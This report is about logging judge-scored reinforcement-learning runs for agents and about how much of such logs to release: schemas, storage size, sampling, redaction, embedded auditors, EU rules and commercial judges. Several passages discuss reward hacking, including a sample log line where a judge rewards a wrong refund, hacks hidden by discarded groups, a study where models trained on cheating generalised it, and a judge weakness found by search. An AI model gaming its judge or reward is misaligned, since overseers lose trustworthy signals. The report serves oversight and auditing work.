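The 21 sets of records that Masters and colleagues released come from benchmarks and collections of finished attempts, not from reinforcement-learning runs. Their argument for keeping rollouts is even stronger for training, because each policy exists for only one iteration. A model tested last year may still be available, but nobody can sample again from the policy that produced the rollouts of iteration 212 unless the developer saved that checkpoint.

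The argument about changing the rules applies only partly to training. Using a new grader on a test changes only the score, but in training the original judge's rewards have already changed the weights. A reader can work out what rewards a second judge would have given the logged rollouts, and even what the first update would have been. But from the second iteration onwards, a policy trained against the second judge would have produced different rollouts, which are not in the log.

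Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used five policies' answers to 4,961 chat prompts to test how well logs from one policy can substitute for outputs from another. One method took a single policy's logged answers and gave more weight to those that another policy was more likely to write. Even in its improved form, it ranked only 47 per cent of policy pairs correctly, which is about chance. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94 per cent correctly. The logged policy had seldom written answers typical of the other policies, and Landesberg and Narayan show that this problem grows quickly with the length of the text. Agent rollouts are usually much longer than chat answers, so a training log is good evidence about the run that took place but poor evidence about how a run with another judge would have gone.

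Several frameworks in the audit also discard any group in which every rollout earned the same reward, because it gives GRPO no training signal. Thinking Machines' service does the same and counts the tokens of discarded groups separately. This saves computing time, but a log that holds only the rollouts used in updates can omit the worst failures. If a policy finds a reply that the judge always accepts, all eight rollouts of a task earn 1, the program discards the group, and the log has no record of the reward hacking in that group.

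### A trace log, field by field

The rollout-card format could hold a training record. Its rows have a column for the policy version, and developers may add their own fields. But it has no dedicated columns for a judge's request or an advantage, so a judge-scored run needs a more specific layout.

The following invented record shows the last turn of a rollout in which a shop's agent handled a refund request. In the file, it would be on one line, with the hashes and token lists in full.

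```json
{"run": "refund-agent-07", "iteration": 212, "task": "retail-0417",
 "rollout": 2, "turn": 4, "status": "completed",
 "checkpoint_hash": "9f2c41d7",
 "observation": "Order 8841: delivered 41 days ago, paid 59.00. Refund limit: 30 days.",
 "action": "issue_refund(order=8841, amount=59.00)",
 "tool_result": "Refund of 59.00 issued.",
 "token_ids": [5121, 88, 1907],
 "logp_sampler": [-0.11, -0.02, -0.64],
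 "logp_trainer": [-0.11, -0.03, -0.66],
 "reference_answer": "Refuse the refund and offer store credit.",
 "reference_version": "v3",
 "judge_request": "Rate from 0 to 1 how well the agent handled the request. Reference: Refuse the refund and offer store credit. Agent's action: issue_refund(order=8841, amount=59.00)",
 "judge_response": "The agent solved the customer's problem quickly. Score: 0.9",
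 "judge_score": 0.9,
 "judge_model_requested": "judge-large",
 "judge_model_returned": "judge-large-2026-09-14",
 "judge_time": "2026-10-02T14:07:31Z", "judge_retries": 1,
 "reward_parts": {"judge": 0.9, "length": -0.05},
 "reward": 0.85, "advantage": 1.73,
 "reward_code": "a41e7c0", "parser": "1.4"}
```

The judge gave a high score to a refund that the agent should have refused, even though the request it received contained the correct answer. Suppose the other three rollouts of this task refused correctly and earned 0.25 each. The mean reward is then 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.26, which gives the wrong refund an advantage of +1.73 and each correct refusal −0.58. These four lines are enough for a reader to see that the update made late refunds more likely.

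| Fields | Question that a reader can answer |
|---|---|
| run, iteration, task, rollout, turn | When in training did this happen, and with which other rollouts did the program compare it? |
| status | Did the attempt finish, or did an error or a limit stop it? |
| checkpoint_hash | Which weights produced the action? |
| observation, action, tool_result | What information did the agent have, what did it do, and what happened next? |
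| token_ids, logp_sampler, logp_trainer | Did the trainer use the same tokens as the sampler, and did it compute the same probabilities? |
| reference_answer, reference_version | What did the judge compare the action with, and has anyone corrected it since? |
| judge_request | What exactly did the judge receive? |
| judge_response, judge_score | What reasons did the judge give, and did the program read the score correctly? |
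| judge_model_requested, judge_model_returned, judge_time | Which model answered, and did it change during the run? |
| judge_retries | How many extra attempts did the program need to get a usable score? |
| reward_parts, reward | Which part of the formula earned the reward? |
| advantage | In which direction, and how strongly, did the update push? |
| reward_code, parser | Which version of the code produced these numbers? |

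The record should include the exact requests sent to each model as well as a readable transcript, because the two can differ. The Valen Team's *Roller* (2026), a system for collecting agent rollouts, was built partly for this reason. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex manage the model's context themselves, for example by compacting a long conversation, so the session log they save can differ from the requests they send. The judge's input can also differ from the transcript. If the training program cuts a long rollout to fit the judge's context, the judge may never receive the turn in which the agent made its mistake, and only the exact request shows the cut.

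Token ids matter for a similar reason. Masters and colleagues cite a public bug report, confirmed by six users, about the open-source training library verl. The training side added to the agent's turns an empty reasoning block that the sampler had never produced. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the marks that separate the policy's own tokens from the rest by tens of tokens. A log of only the sampler's text would not show the error.

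Verma trained a search agent on a reward that summed several terms, and found it useful to see those terms separately. The agent's scores for grounding, cost and redundancy improved while it gave fewer exactly correct answers, and the total reward showed no sign of the problem. Verma also recommends recording a version number for the reward code and the parser, because otherwise nobody can interpret old lines of the record after the code changes.

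Facts that stay the same throughout a run belong in a separate file, which Verma calls the run manifest, instead of on every line. The manifest lists the model revision, library versions, hashes of the tokenizer and chat template, the method of averaging the loss, the seeds, the data filter and the evaluation script. These details matter because the algorithm's name is not enough to determine how the program computed the update. TRL alone offers five variants of GRPO.

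The manifest should also hold the exact launch command. Verma tested a method that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. With the same models, the acceptance rate fell from about 0.283 to 0.0005 under a later version of the inference program. Some of the earlier test's launch settings had been lost, so Verma could not say whether the new version alone caused the drop.

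### What existing tools save

Developers can base such a log on existing tools and formats. verl's *Trace Function Usage Instructions* describe a function that records each rollout as it happens. Landesberg and Narayan give a minimal schema for logging judged outputs, and Verma lists the columns of a reward audit with one line per rollout. The following table compares these three with the files from Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service.

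| | Thinking Machines | verl | Landesberg and Narayan | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Iteration, group, rollout, step | Iteration, task, rollout | Prompt, optional time window or traffic source | Run, iteration, sample, dataset |
| Text | Lengths for every rollout; full text for four groups by default | Optional decoded text | Prompt and full answer | Full answer and tool calls; only a digest of tool results |
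| Tokens | Counts | Token ids | Token ids and log-probabilities | None |
| Judge | Grading details within the full transcripts | Only if the developer traces that function | Score, rubric, sampling settings, snapshot hash | None; programs compute the reward |
| Reward | Total, final and per step | Not a standard field | None, since no training takes place | Total and separate parts |
| Versions | Configuration and local code changes | Experiment name | Checkpoint hash and seed | Reward-code and parser versions |

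Thinking Machines' rollout summaries are good for plotting rewards and lengths. They give the length of the observation and the action at each step, so a reader can see that the agent wrote 400 tokens but not what it wrote. The text is in the transcript file, called a logtree, and a developer who wants all of it must raise the limit on logged groups before the run starts.

verl records the inputs, outputs and times of the functions that a developer has marked for tracing. By default only a few functions carry the mark. If the one that calls the judge is not among them, the trace will contain the whole conversation with the tools and nothing about the verdict. Verma met a related difficulty: verl often passes the reward function only the policy's text and the correct answer. The program then has to extract the tool calls from the text before it can log them.

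The schema from Landesberg and Narayan comes closest to recording what a judge did, and it includes a ledger that counts removed rows by reason, much like a drops manifest. But it keeps the judge's score without the written response. It also calls for a hash of the judge's snapshot, which a developer can compute for an open-weight model but not for a commercial one, where the developer has only a name, such as gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14, the judge Landesberg and Narayan used in their experiments. None of the four layouts requires both the raw response and the model name that the provider returned, so a developer who trains against a commercial judge has to add them.

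rLLM, a training framework from Berkeley, avoids some of these gaps by recording calls at a gateway. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the gateway stores the token ids and log-probabilities of each call before the agent receives the answer. This works with any agent and needs no changes to its code. Sending the judge's calls through a similar gateway would capture every request and response in one place. Good capture does not guarantee a complete record, though. In the audit, Masters and colleagues found that rLLM discarded attempts without a valid trajectory and did not pass on the list of those it had discarded.

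A common format also lets readers check logs automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes a schema for the logs of agent teams and a small program that checks for missing fields, duplicate identifiers, broken links between events and negative costs. A log that passes these checks can still be false, but they catch the accidental damage that makes many released files unusable.

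### What developers have released

*PRM-agent-rl-artifacts*, a public dataset on Hugging Face, contains rollouts from three GRPO runs. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model learned household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. In the other two, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search tool. Each file covers one iteration, and each line holds the prompt, response and reward of one rollout. The dataset also includes evaluations of saved checkpoints.

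A reader can use these files to follow how the agents' behaviour changed, look for rewards that don't fit the text, and regroup rollouts with matching prompts to compute their advantages. The dataset's description lists no token ids, code versions or judge fields. The three columns may be enough when a program computes the reward, since a reader can run the same program. If a judge scored the run, readers could disagree with a reward but couldn't find out what the judge had received or why it gave that score.

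The description also shows 42 downloads in a month, which suggests that developers who publish the full record may spend effort on logs that hardly anyone reads. Even so, one careful reader is enough to find a fault, and developers are often the first to benefit from their own records. Verma, for example, went back to old logs with new questions and got findings without any new training.

*TRACER* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to decide how much of each tool's output an agent keeps in its context, has a more limited release. It includes the training loop, reward functions and tests, but no rollouts, checkpoints or inputs to the paper's tables, because the agent is a private production system. The paper acknowledges that readers can inspect the code, run the tests and try the method on their own compatible system, but cannot check the published numbers.

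*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, by contrast, releases the judges' scores for every answer, the audit labels and the human annotators' labels, along with the saved answers, configurations and scripts. The paper also lists every family of runs with its outcome, including those that its main text does not use. This list guards against selective reporting of runs, which even a perfect log of a single run cannot reveal. The models in these runs answered questions, so the records are simpler than those of an agent with tools, but they show that a research group can publish nearly everything from a judge-scored run.

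### How large a full log is

A rough estimate for a text-based agent suggests that size is not the main obstacle to publishing the full record, although developers sometimes treat it as such. The estimate is for a hypothetical run of 300 iterations, with 32 tasks per iteration and eight rollouts per task, which makes 76,800 rollouts. Eight is the group size in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents. In this hypothetical run, an average rollout has 20,000 tokens, of which the policy wrote 5,000, and the log stores numbers in a compact binary form.

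| Part of the record | Calculation | Size per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rollout | 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 80 KB |
| Token ids | 20,000 × 4 bytes | 80 KB |
| Log-probabilities from sampler and trainer | 5,000 × 2 × 4 bytes | 40 KB |
| Judge request and response | The text again, plus instructions and verdict | 85 KB |
| Total | | 285 KB |

The log of the whole run is about 22 GB before compression. One checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so a group that can publish two checkpoints can publish this log.

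Actual sizes vary widely. The tau-bench records that Masters and colleagues released take 91 KB per attempt, so 76,800 rollouts would need 7 GB. Their MAESTRO records, which include much more detail about each process, take about 4 MB per run, or 309 GB for the same number of rollouts. verl comes with a warning that its traces can reach dozens of gigabytes per day.

The size of the log depends largely on its layout. An agent's request at each turn usually repeats the entire conversation so far, so a log that stores every request in full for a 20-turn rollout holds about ten times as much text as the finished conversation. Storing only the new text at each turn avoids this repetition, but if the agent's software shortens or rewrites the earlier context, the log needs the new version in full.

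Images also take more space than text. In the training experiment of *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), each iteration had two tasks with eight rollouts each, for up to 300 iterations. The judge received 48 screenshots per rollout. Over 300 iterations, that makes 230,400 screenshots from only 4,800 rollouts. They would take up about 9 GB, assuming 40 KB each. The rollouts may have included more screens, since the judge received an evenly spaced selection.

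### What sampling loses

A developer can reduce the volume by logging only some of the rollouts. In verl, each worker process can choose a few tasks at random in every iteration and trace all their rollouts. With four workers, five tasks per worker and four rollouts per task, it records 80 traces per iteration. Keeping all of a task's rollouts is sensible, because an auditor can't recompute an advantage from a single rollout.

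A random sample is good enough for studying common behaviour. The run in the estimate has 9,600 groups. If a developer logs four of the 32 groups in each iteration at random, the sample contains 1,200. A behaviour that appears in 5 per cent of all groups would appear in about 60 of the sampled groups, which is plenty to study.

A sample can omit rare behaviour entirely. Suppose a new trick for fooling the judge appears in only ten groups in the run. Each group has a 7 in 8 chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is (7/8)^10, or about 26 per cent. Even if the sample includes one, a reader will probably not see when the trick first appeared or how it spread. These early cases matter most for explaining how the final policy learned its behaviour. Readers also cannot recompute the published reward curve exactly from a sample.

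Verma suggests logging evaluations in full and sampling the training rollouts if there are too many. For a run scored by a model judge, this discards the wrong records, because only the training rollouts and their verdicts can explain the changes in the weights. It would be better to keep an index with the identifiers, status, scores and a short verdict for every rollout, and to sample only the large fields. At 2 KB per rollout, the index for 76,800 rollouts takes about 150 MB. With it, a reader could spot an unusual group even when its full text is missing.

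### What to release

The minimum below lets others re-score the rollouts, inspect the judge's reasons and count what the program left out. Privacy or a contract may prevent a developer from publishing some of it. The rollout-card format allows for this with a drops manifest, which records which fields are missing, why they are missing, and whether the remaining files are complete, redacted or restricted.

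**Minimum release**

- The run manifest, the launch command and the code that builds the judge's request and turns its response into a reward.
- The tasks and reference answers, with version numbers.
- One entry for every rollout that the policy started, including failed and discarded ones, with its identifiers, status, reward and advantage.
- The full text of the rollouts, or of a random sample of whole groups if the volume is too large.
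- For every verdict, the exact request, the raw response, the parsed score, the model name that the provider returned, the time and the number of retries.
- A drops manifest for each published number.

**Fuller release, in addition**

- Token ids, with log-probabilities from both the sampler and the trainer.
- The response or error message from every failed judge call.
- Checkpoints at regular intervals, with the hashes that link them to the log.
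- The environment, including container images, the search index and any simulated users.
- The same records for the evaluations of the finished agent.
- A list of all the runs in the project, including those that the paper does not use.
- Human labels for a sample of the verdicts, and the scripts that compute the published numbers.

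## The view that logs should be released only in part or only to chosen auditors

A log of every observation, action and verdict may include material that the developer has promised to keep private or that belongs to someone else. Some developers and evaluators therefore prefer to publish only part of the log, or to show all of it to a few auditors who agree to keep it confidential. They have several reasons, most of which apply only to some parts of a log.

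### Personal data, secrets and other people's text

Logs of an agent's tool calls can contain sensitive data. If a customer-service agent looks up an order in a real shop's database, the customer's name and address appear in the log twice, once in the rollout and again in the judge's request. A coding agent may open a file that contains a password. Fireworks AI's *Agent Tracing*, the documentation of a commercial training service, warns developers never to record secrets or raw sensitive data, and to store identifiers or hashes in place of full content where they can. A developer who follows this warning will often be unable to offer an exact replay, because that requires the full content.

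Removing names from logs may not protect the people in them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name, and reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one woman from her searches. Rollouts from real users could expose people in the same way, although this is inferred from search logs, not measured in training logs. The risk is very small when the customers are simulated and the orders invented, and greatest for agents that learn on live systems, like the private production agent behind *TRACER*.

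Logs from agents that read the open web may contain copyrighted text. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) tests a tool that compiles a file about a named expert from essays, talks and interviews, and stores up to 50,000 characters of each web page it extracts. Kassis points out that public access to a page does not give anyone the right to redistribute it, and that a service built on such a tool needs a way to delete stored text when the source is withdrawn. Once a log is published, nobody can delete the copies that others have downloaded. The search agents of Jayadas and colleagues avoid this problem because they read only Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying with attribution.

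### The terms of the judge's provider

A developer who uses a commercial judge accepts the provider's terms, and the large providers restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. The wording differed in the versions of 2025:

- OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products. They made exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for classifiers that the customer does not distribute.
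- Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using the service to build a competing product, which included training competing models. They also barred customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so.
- Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it.

Providers revise these terms, so a developer should keep a copy of the version that applied when the run took place.

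These clauses are about building models, and publishing a verdict doesn't itself involve building one. But in a judge-scored run, the developer has already used the judge's output to train a model. Kovrigin and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on GPT-4.1's predictions. It is debatable whether a small model that writes installation scripts competes with OpenAI, and a developer who is unsure may not want to publish a dated file of every verdict. Anthropic's clause about supporting others raises a second worry, that someone else could train a competing model on the published verdicts.

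Some researchers publish verdicts anyway. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, released the text of the verdicts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave on short programs. That project carried less contractual risk than a training run because the verdicts were used only to select programs, not to update any model's weights.

### Rivals, spoiled tests and bad examples

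Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it can work better than repeating the original training. For its 2025 report on the model R1, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The new model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a base model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent.

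A training log is useful for imitating a model because it records the reward for every rollout. If half of the 76,800 rollouts in the earlier size estimate succeeded, a rival could select 38,400 good examples with a line of code, without paying for a judge or building an environment. Frontier developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to withhold the text of rollouts. That reason is weak for a university group training an 8-billion-parameter model, since companies with better models would learn little from its outputs. A rival could not use the numerical scores alone to imitate a model.

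Published reference answers can also spoil a test, because later models may train on them or look them up. Gozel cites a report by the software company Cursor that restricting what coding agents could retrieve changed their success on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro by up to 20.7 percentage points, with large differences between models. In a small experiment by Kassis, an agent with a file compiled from the texts behind 20 obscure questions answered all 20, while agents that relied on memory answered at most 10. Developers can avoid most of this harm by publishing the reference answers for training tasks and keeping those for test tasks private, as long as the two sets don't overlap.

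The last objection is that later models may learn reward hacking from published logs of it. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing poems to exploit a flawed grading method. The models then cheated on new kinds of task and preferred graders who knew less. They were trained on a concentrated set of bad examples, whereas a published log would be a tiny fraction of a later model's training text, and the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

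Keeping logs secret would not prevent cheating. In Gozel's experiment, the first round of a simple search found a weakness in the judge without any examples of cheating to copy, and all the runs together cost about £27. Secrecy would also make it harder for developers to learn about such weaknesses and fix them.

### Forms of partial release

Developers have several options between releasing the full log and releasing only a single score, and they can use the rollout cards of Masters and colleagues to state which one they chose.

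| Form of release | What a reader can still do | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted log, with placeholders for names and secrets | Follow the agent's actions and read the judge's reasons | Exact re-scoring, because a second judge would receive altered text |
| Gated access to the full log for people who sign an agreement | Everything that the full log allows | The freedom to publish the passages behind a finding |
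| Hashes in place of text | Confirm a text that the developer reveals later | Any view of what the agent did |
| Scores without prompts or answers | Recompute advantages and count failures | Any way to tell whether a verdict was right |

The usefulness of a partial log depends on what the developer removes, as the refund record from the previous section shows. The customer's name has no bearing on the verdict, so the developer can replace it with a placeholder without hiding anything the reader needs. But if the developer removes the whole tool output, the reader cannot see that the parcel arrived 41 days ago and that the limit was 30. If only the scores remain, the reader can still recompute the advantages but cannot discover that the judge rewarded a mistake.

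A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Hashes hide long texts well, but short ones can be guessed. The order number in the record, 8841, is one of only 10,000 four-digit numbers, so anyone can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random string to the text before hashing prevents this, but the developer must keep the string safe, because without it nobody can later confirm what the text was.

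Gated access works only if the people admitted can keep secrets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by codename.

### Two partial releases compared

Gozel and Kassis both published part of their work in 2026, and they chose different parts. Neither wrote about reinforcement learning, but both relied on commercial judges and so faced the same decisions about release.

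Gozel studied a defence against reward hacking called commit-first judging. The judge solves the task and fixes its own answer before it sees the candidate's, and accepts the candidate's answer only if the two match. To test this, Gozel had one model write short Python programs in rounds of eight. Half of each program's score came from its pass rate on visible tests and half from the judge's rating, and the best two programs seeded the next round. A second set of tests, hidden from the search, checked whether the programs were correct.

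The release includes a record of every program with the judge's written verdict, the task descriptions, both sets of tests, the reference solutions and a script that reruns the hidden tests. Gozel withholds the judge configurations, the search code and every prompt sent to a model. She says readers can reconstruct the judge from public documentation and the released material is enough to check the paper's claims. Gozel discloses that she is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

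With these files, a reader can reproduce all 1,642 hidden-test scores without paying for model calls. The reader can also compare a verdict with the program it describes. On one task, a program had to merge intervals that touch, but it also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. Readers can also measure the effect of errors in the tests. Gozel found that one hidden test for this task checked something the task did not require. Without that test, the programs' average correctness in the first run falls from 0.68 to 0.52, and the script reproduces both figures.

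The script doesn't reproduce the judge's ratings, however. To repeat them, a reader must rebuild the request from version 4.1.5 of the evaluation library DeepEval and its documentation, with no original to check it against. If the new ratings differ, the cause could be a different prompt, a change in the model or random variation.

Kassis released the expert files and the toolkit that builds them, but not the experiment runs or the stored web pages. Readers can run the toolkit on a new name, inspect its code and look for faults in the finished files. Kassis reports such faults in four of the 22 sets of files, each of which contains a source identifier that leads nowhere.

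Readers can't check the experimental results in this way, because they don't have the answers or the judges' verdicts. Four judges compared 112 pairs of answers and decided which sounded more like the expert. They preferred the tool's answers in 37, 51, 41 and 47 per cent of cases, and Kassis concludes that relying on a single judge is unsafe. Repeating the experiment may not show whether the percentages were right, because, as Kassis notes, a provider can change the model behind a name.

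Kassis mentions omitting the runs in a passage about copyright. Copyright explains the missing web pages better than the missing verdicts, since Kassis could probably have published the judges' choices and scores without reprinting any source. Gozel's records, which lack prompts, are more useful for checking a result than Kassis's toolkit, which is complete but includes no runs.

### Auditors inside the companies

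As another compromise, frontier developers have begun to let a few outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and internal tools.

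Their remit could extend to judge-scored training. In the pledge that led to the arrangement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A judge and its verdicts are part of such a pipeline. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, describes evaluators who observe models during training. But these are statements of purpose and do not entitle an evaluator to any particular file.

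In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' controls. To answer it well, they would need to see which behaviour earned reward, but their access is subject to agreed limits.
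- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they detect reward hacking. This is a review of tests and not of the training record.

Apollo Research has a more ambitious plan for outsiders to assess whole training runs. Its *Scheming research*, an index of its papers, lists checkpoints, training environments and reward signals among the topics of these assessments. According to its *All Science Papers*, a major obstacle is that inspecting these runs closely requires access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world.

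Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what their assessors publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

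METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of partial release, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

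METR still published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had less freedom to publish a year earlier, when it reviewed OpenAI's experiments on the misuse of an open-weight model (METR, 2025). A nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish that account.

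### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the training data came from. It does not have to include individual rollouts or verdicts, so a provider could meet these requirements by describing the judge and the reward formula.

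The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to automatically log events while they operate. Those logs do not record how the systems were trained.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can also demand additional information that it needs to assess compliance, and it can carry out its own evaluations. It could probably obtain a file of verdicts this way, but only if the provider had saved them. The public would not see the file, because the Act binds the authorities to confidentiality. Providers have to publish only a summary of the content used for training.

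These duties are less likely to apply to most groups that train an existing open-weight model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The small academic runs described in earlier sections would fall far below this threshold.

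### Few auditors, chosen by the company

Critics reply that a few invited auditors can't replace public scrutiny. Six auditors working 40 hours a week would need about a year to spend ten minutes on each of the 76,800 rollouts in the earlier estimate, and a frontier developer has many runs. Auditors must therefore sample the log or have a model read it, and both methods can miss rare behaviour.

Auditors also depend on the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it examines, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, so Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to bank supervisors does not hold on this point. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four large developers, acknowledges that the need for good relations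 with them shaped how METR worked. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that such an auditor can still report unwelcome findings, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened a major product.

Auditors also depend on a developer when it pays them. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

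OpenAI's programme also drew criticism for its limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as an employee. Safety researchers told the broadcaster NPR that the pilot fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot breaks the promise but still welcomes it, because nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone and the four organisations are credible.

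Auditors could make their findings easier to check by recording the identifiers of the rollouts behind each finding. A second team with access to the same log could then read those rollouts and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If the developer also published a table of identifiers, rewards and failure codes, outsiders could confirm the auditors' counts without reading private text, though they would still rely on the auditors to say whether the judge's scores were right.

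## Can a run scored by a commercial model be repeated?

Nobody can count on repeating a run exactly with a live commercial judge, because the judge would have to give the same verdicts again. The provider can withdraw the model, change how it runs or reject the original settings. Even when the provider changes nothing, a commercial model often answers an identical request differently an hour later. Stored verdicts can replace the judge in some checks, though.

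### Is the judge still available?

The installation-script model that Kovrigin and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 as judge is a good test case because they released the training code and the trained weights. Training ran for 45 iterations with a batch size of 64, so GPT-4.1 gave about 2,880 verdicts if each item in a batch was one script.

OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change to the API, the interface through which programs call the model. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 still answered every request sent to it in August. A reader could therefore have run the released code with GPT-4.1 that summer, though perhaps not with the snapshot used in the original run, because Kovrigin and colleagues' account of the training setup names GPT-4.1 without specifying a snapshot.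 Anyone planning to run the code now would first need to check whether OpenAI has announced a shutdown date.

OpenAI sorts its models into three states. An active model has no announced retirement, a deprecated model works until a published date, and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI can give months of notice. On 2 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down the image model gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December. But snapshots are available for a short time compared with the length of a research project. *Deprecation notice* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI email that set 23 July 2026 as the last day for gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11 and computer-use-preview-2025-03-11, about 16 months after the dates in their names. A group that trained against one of them in the summer of 2025 and published a year later would have left its readers a few weeks to repeat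 the work.

The finished agent can still be tested after the judge is withdrawn, because Kovrigin and colleagues' final tests do not use GPT-4.1. But readers can no longer train a second agent against the same judge to see whether the gain appears again.

### Names that do not fix the model

Many providers offer an alias, an undated name that they can point at a newer snapshot, so it is safer to request a model by its dated name. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long-term assistants, Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent their requests to "deepseek-v4-pro" but recorded the versioned name deepseek-v4-pro-0813. Without that record, a later reader could not tell which version had answered. Zhu and Zhang found that one provider had retired its rolling aliases in mid-2026, and that another states that its alias is not tied to a version.

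A dated model name may fix the weights without fixing the model's behaviour. Zhu and Zhang cite Anthropic's documentation, according to which the weights behind a model ID are fixed but changes to the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior". In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) prefer open-weight judges partly because commercial models can be silently updated or withdrawn. Their example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring and which three popular chat benchmarks use as their judge.

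Open-weight models raise a similar problem when a developer rents them. Services such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of several companies that host the same model, and the hosts may run it with different software or numerical precision. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) used a model to control a simulated chemical plant. Rosenthal chose a single host and allowed no fallback to another. Rosenthal turned off the model's reasoning mode, but the host's chat template ignored that setting, so the model reasoned before every answer. If someone repeated the experiment with the same settings on another host, the model might answer without reasoning.

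### Settings that the provider refuses or ignores

A careful developer sets the temperature to 0 and supplies a seed, but some commercial models accept neither. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all. Zhu and Zhang made 270 calls to find out how providers handled the settings they needed. One provider accepted only a temperature of 0.6. Mistral returned an error when the request contained a seed.

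Silent failures are worse because the run continues. One provider ignored a documented limit on output length, and the model's default reasoning mode exceeded it 39-fold. In another test, Zhu and Zhang's own software failed to pass on the instruction that turned reasoning off. All 100 requests received a response, but every response hit the length limit before reaching a usable ranking. A training program that counts an unreadable verdict as zero would have recorded 100 bad rewards.

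Hidden reasoning also limits what a log can preserve. Some commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning, or an encrypted or signed block that the developer can send back but cannot read or edit. This matters most when a judge takes several turns, for example to open files before it decides. To replay the last turn, a reader must resend the earlier blocks, and the provider may reject them if they come from a different model or if someone has redacted the text around them. If it does, the reader has to restart the judgement, and the judge may open different files.

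### Rate limits and price

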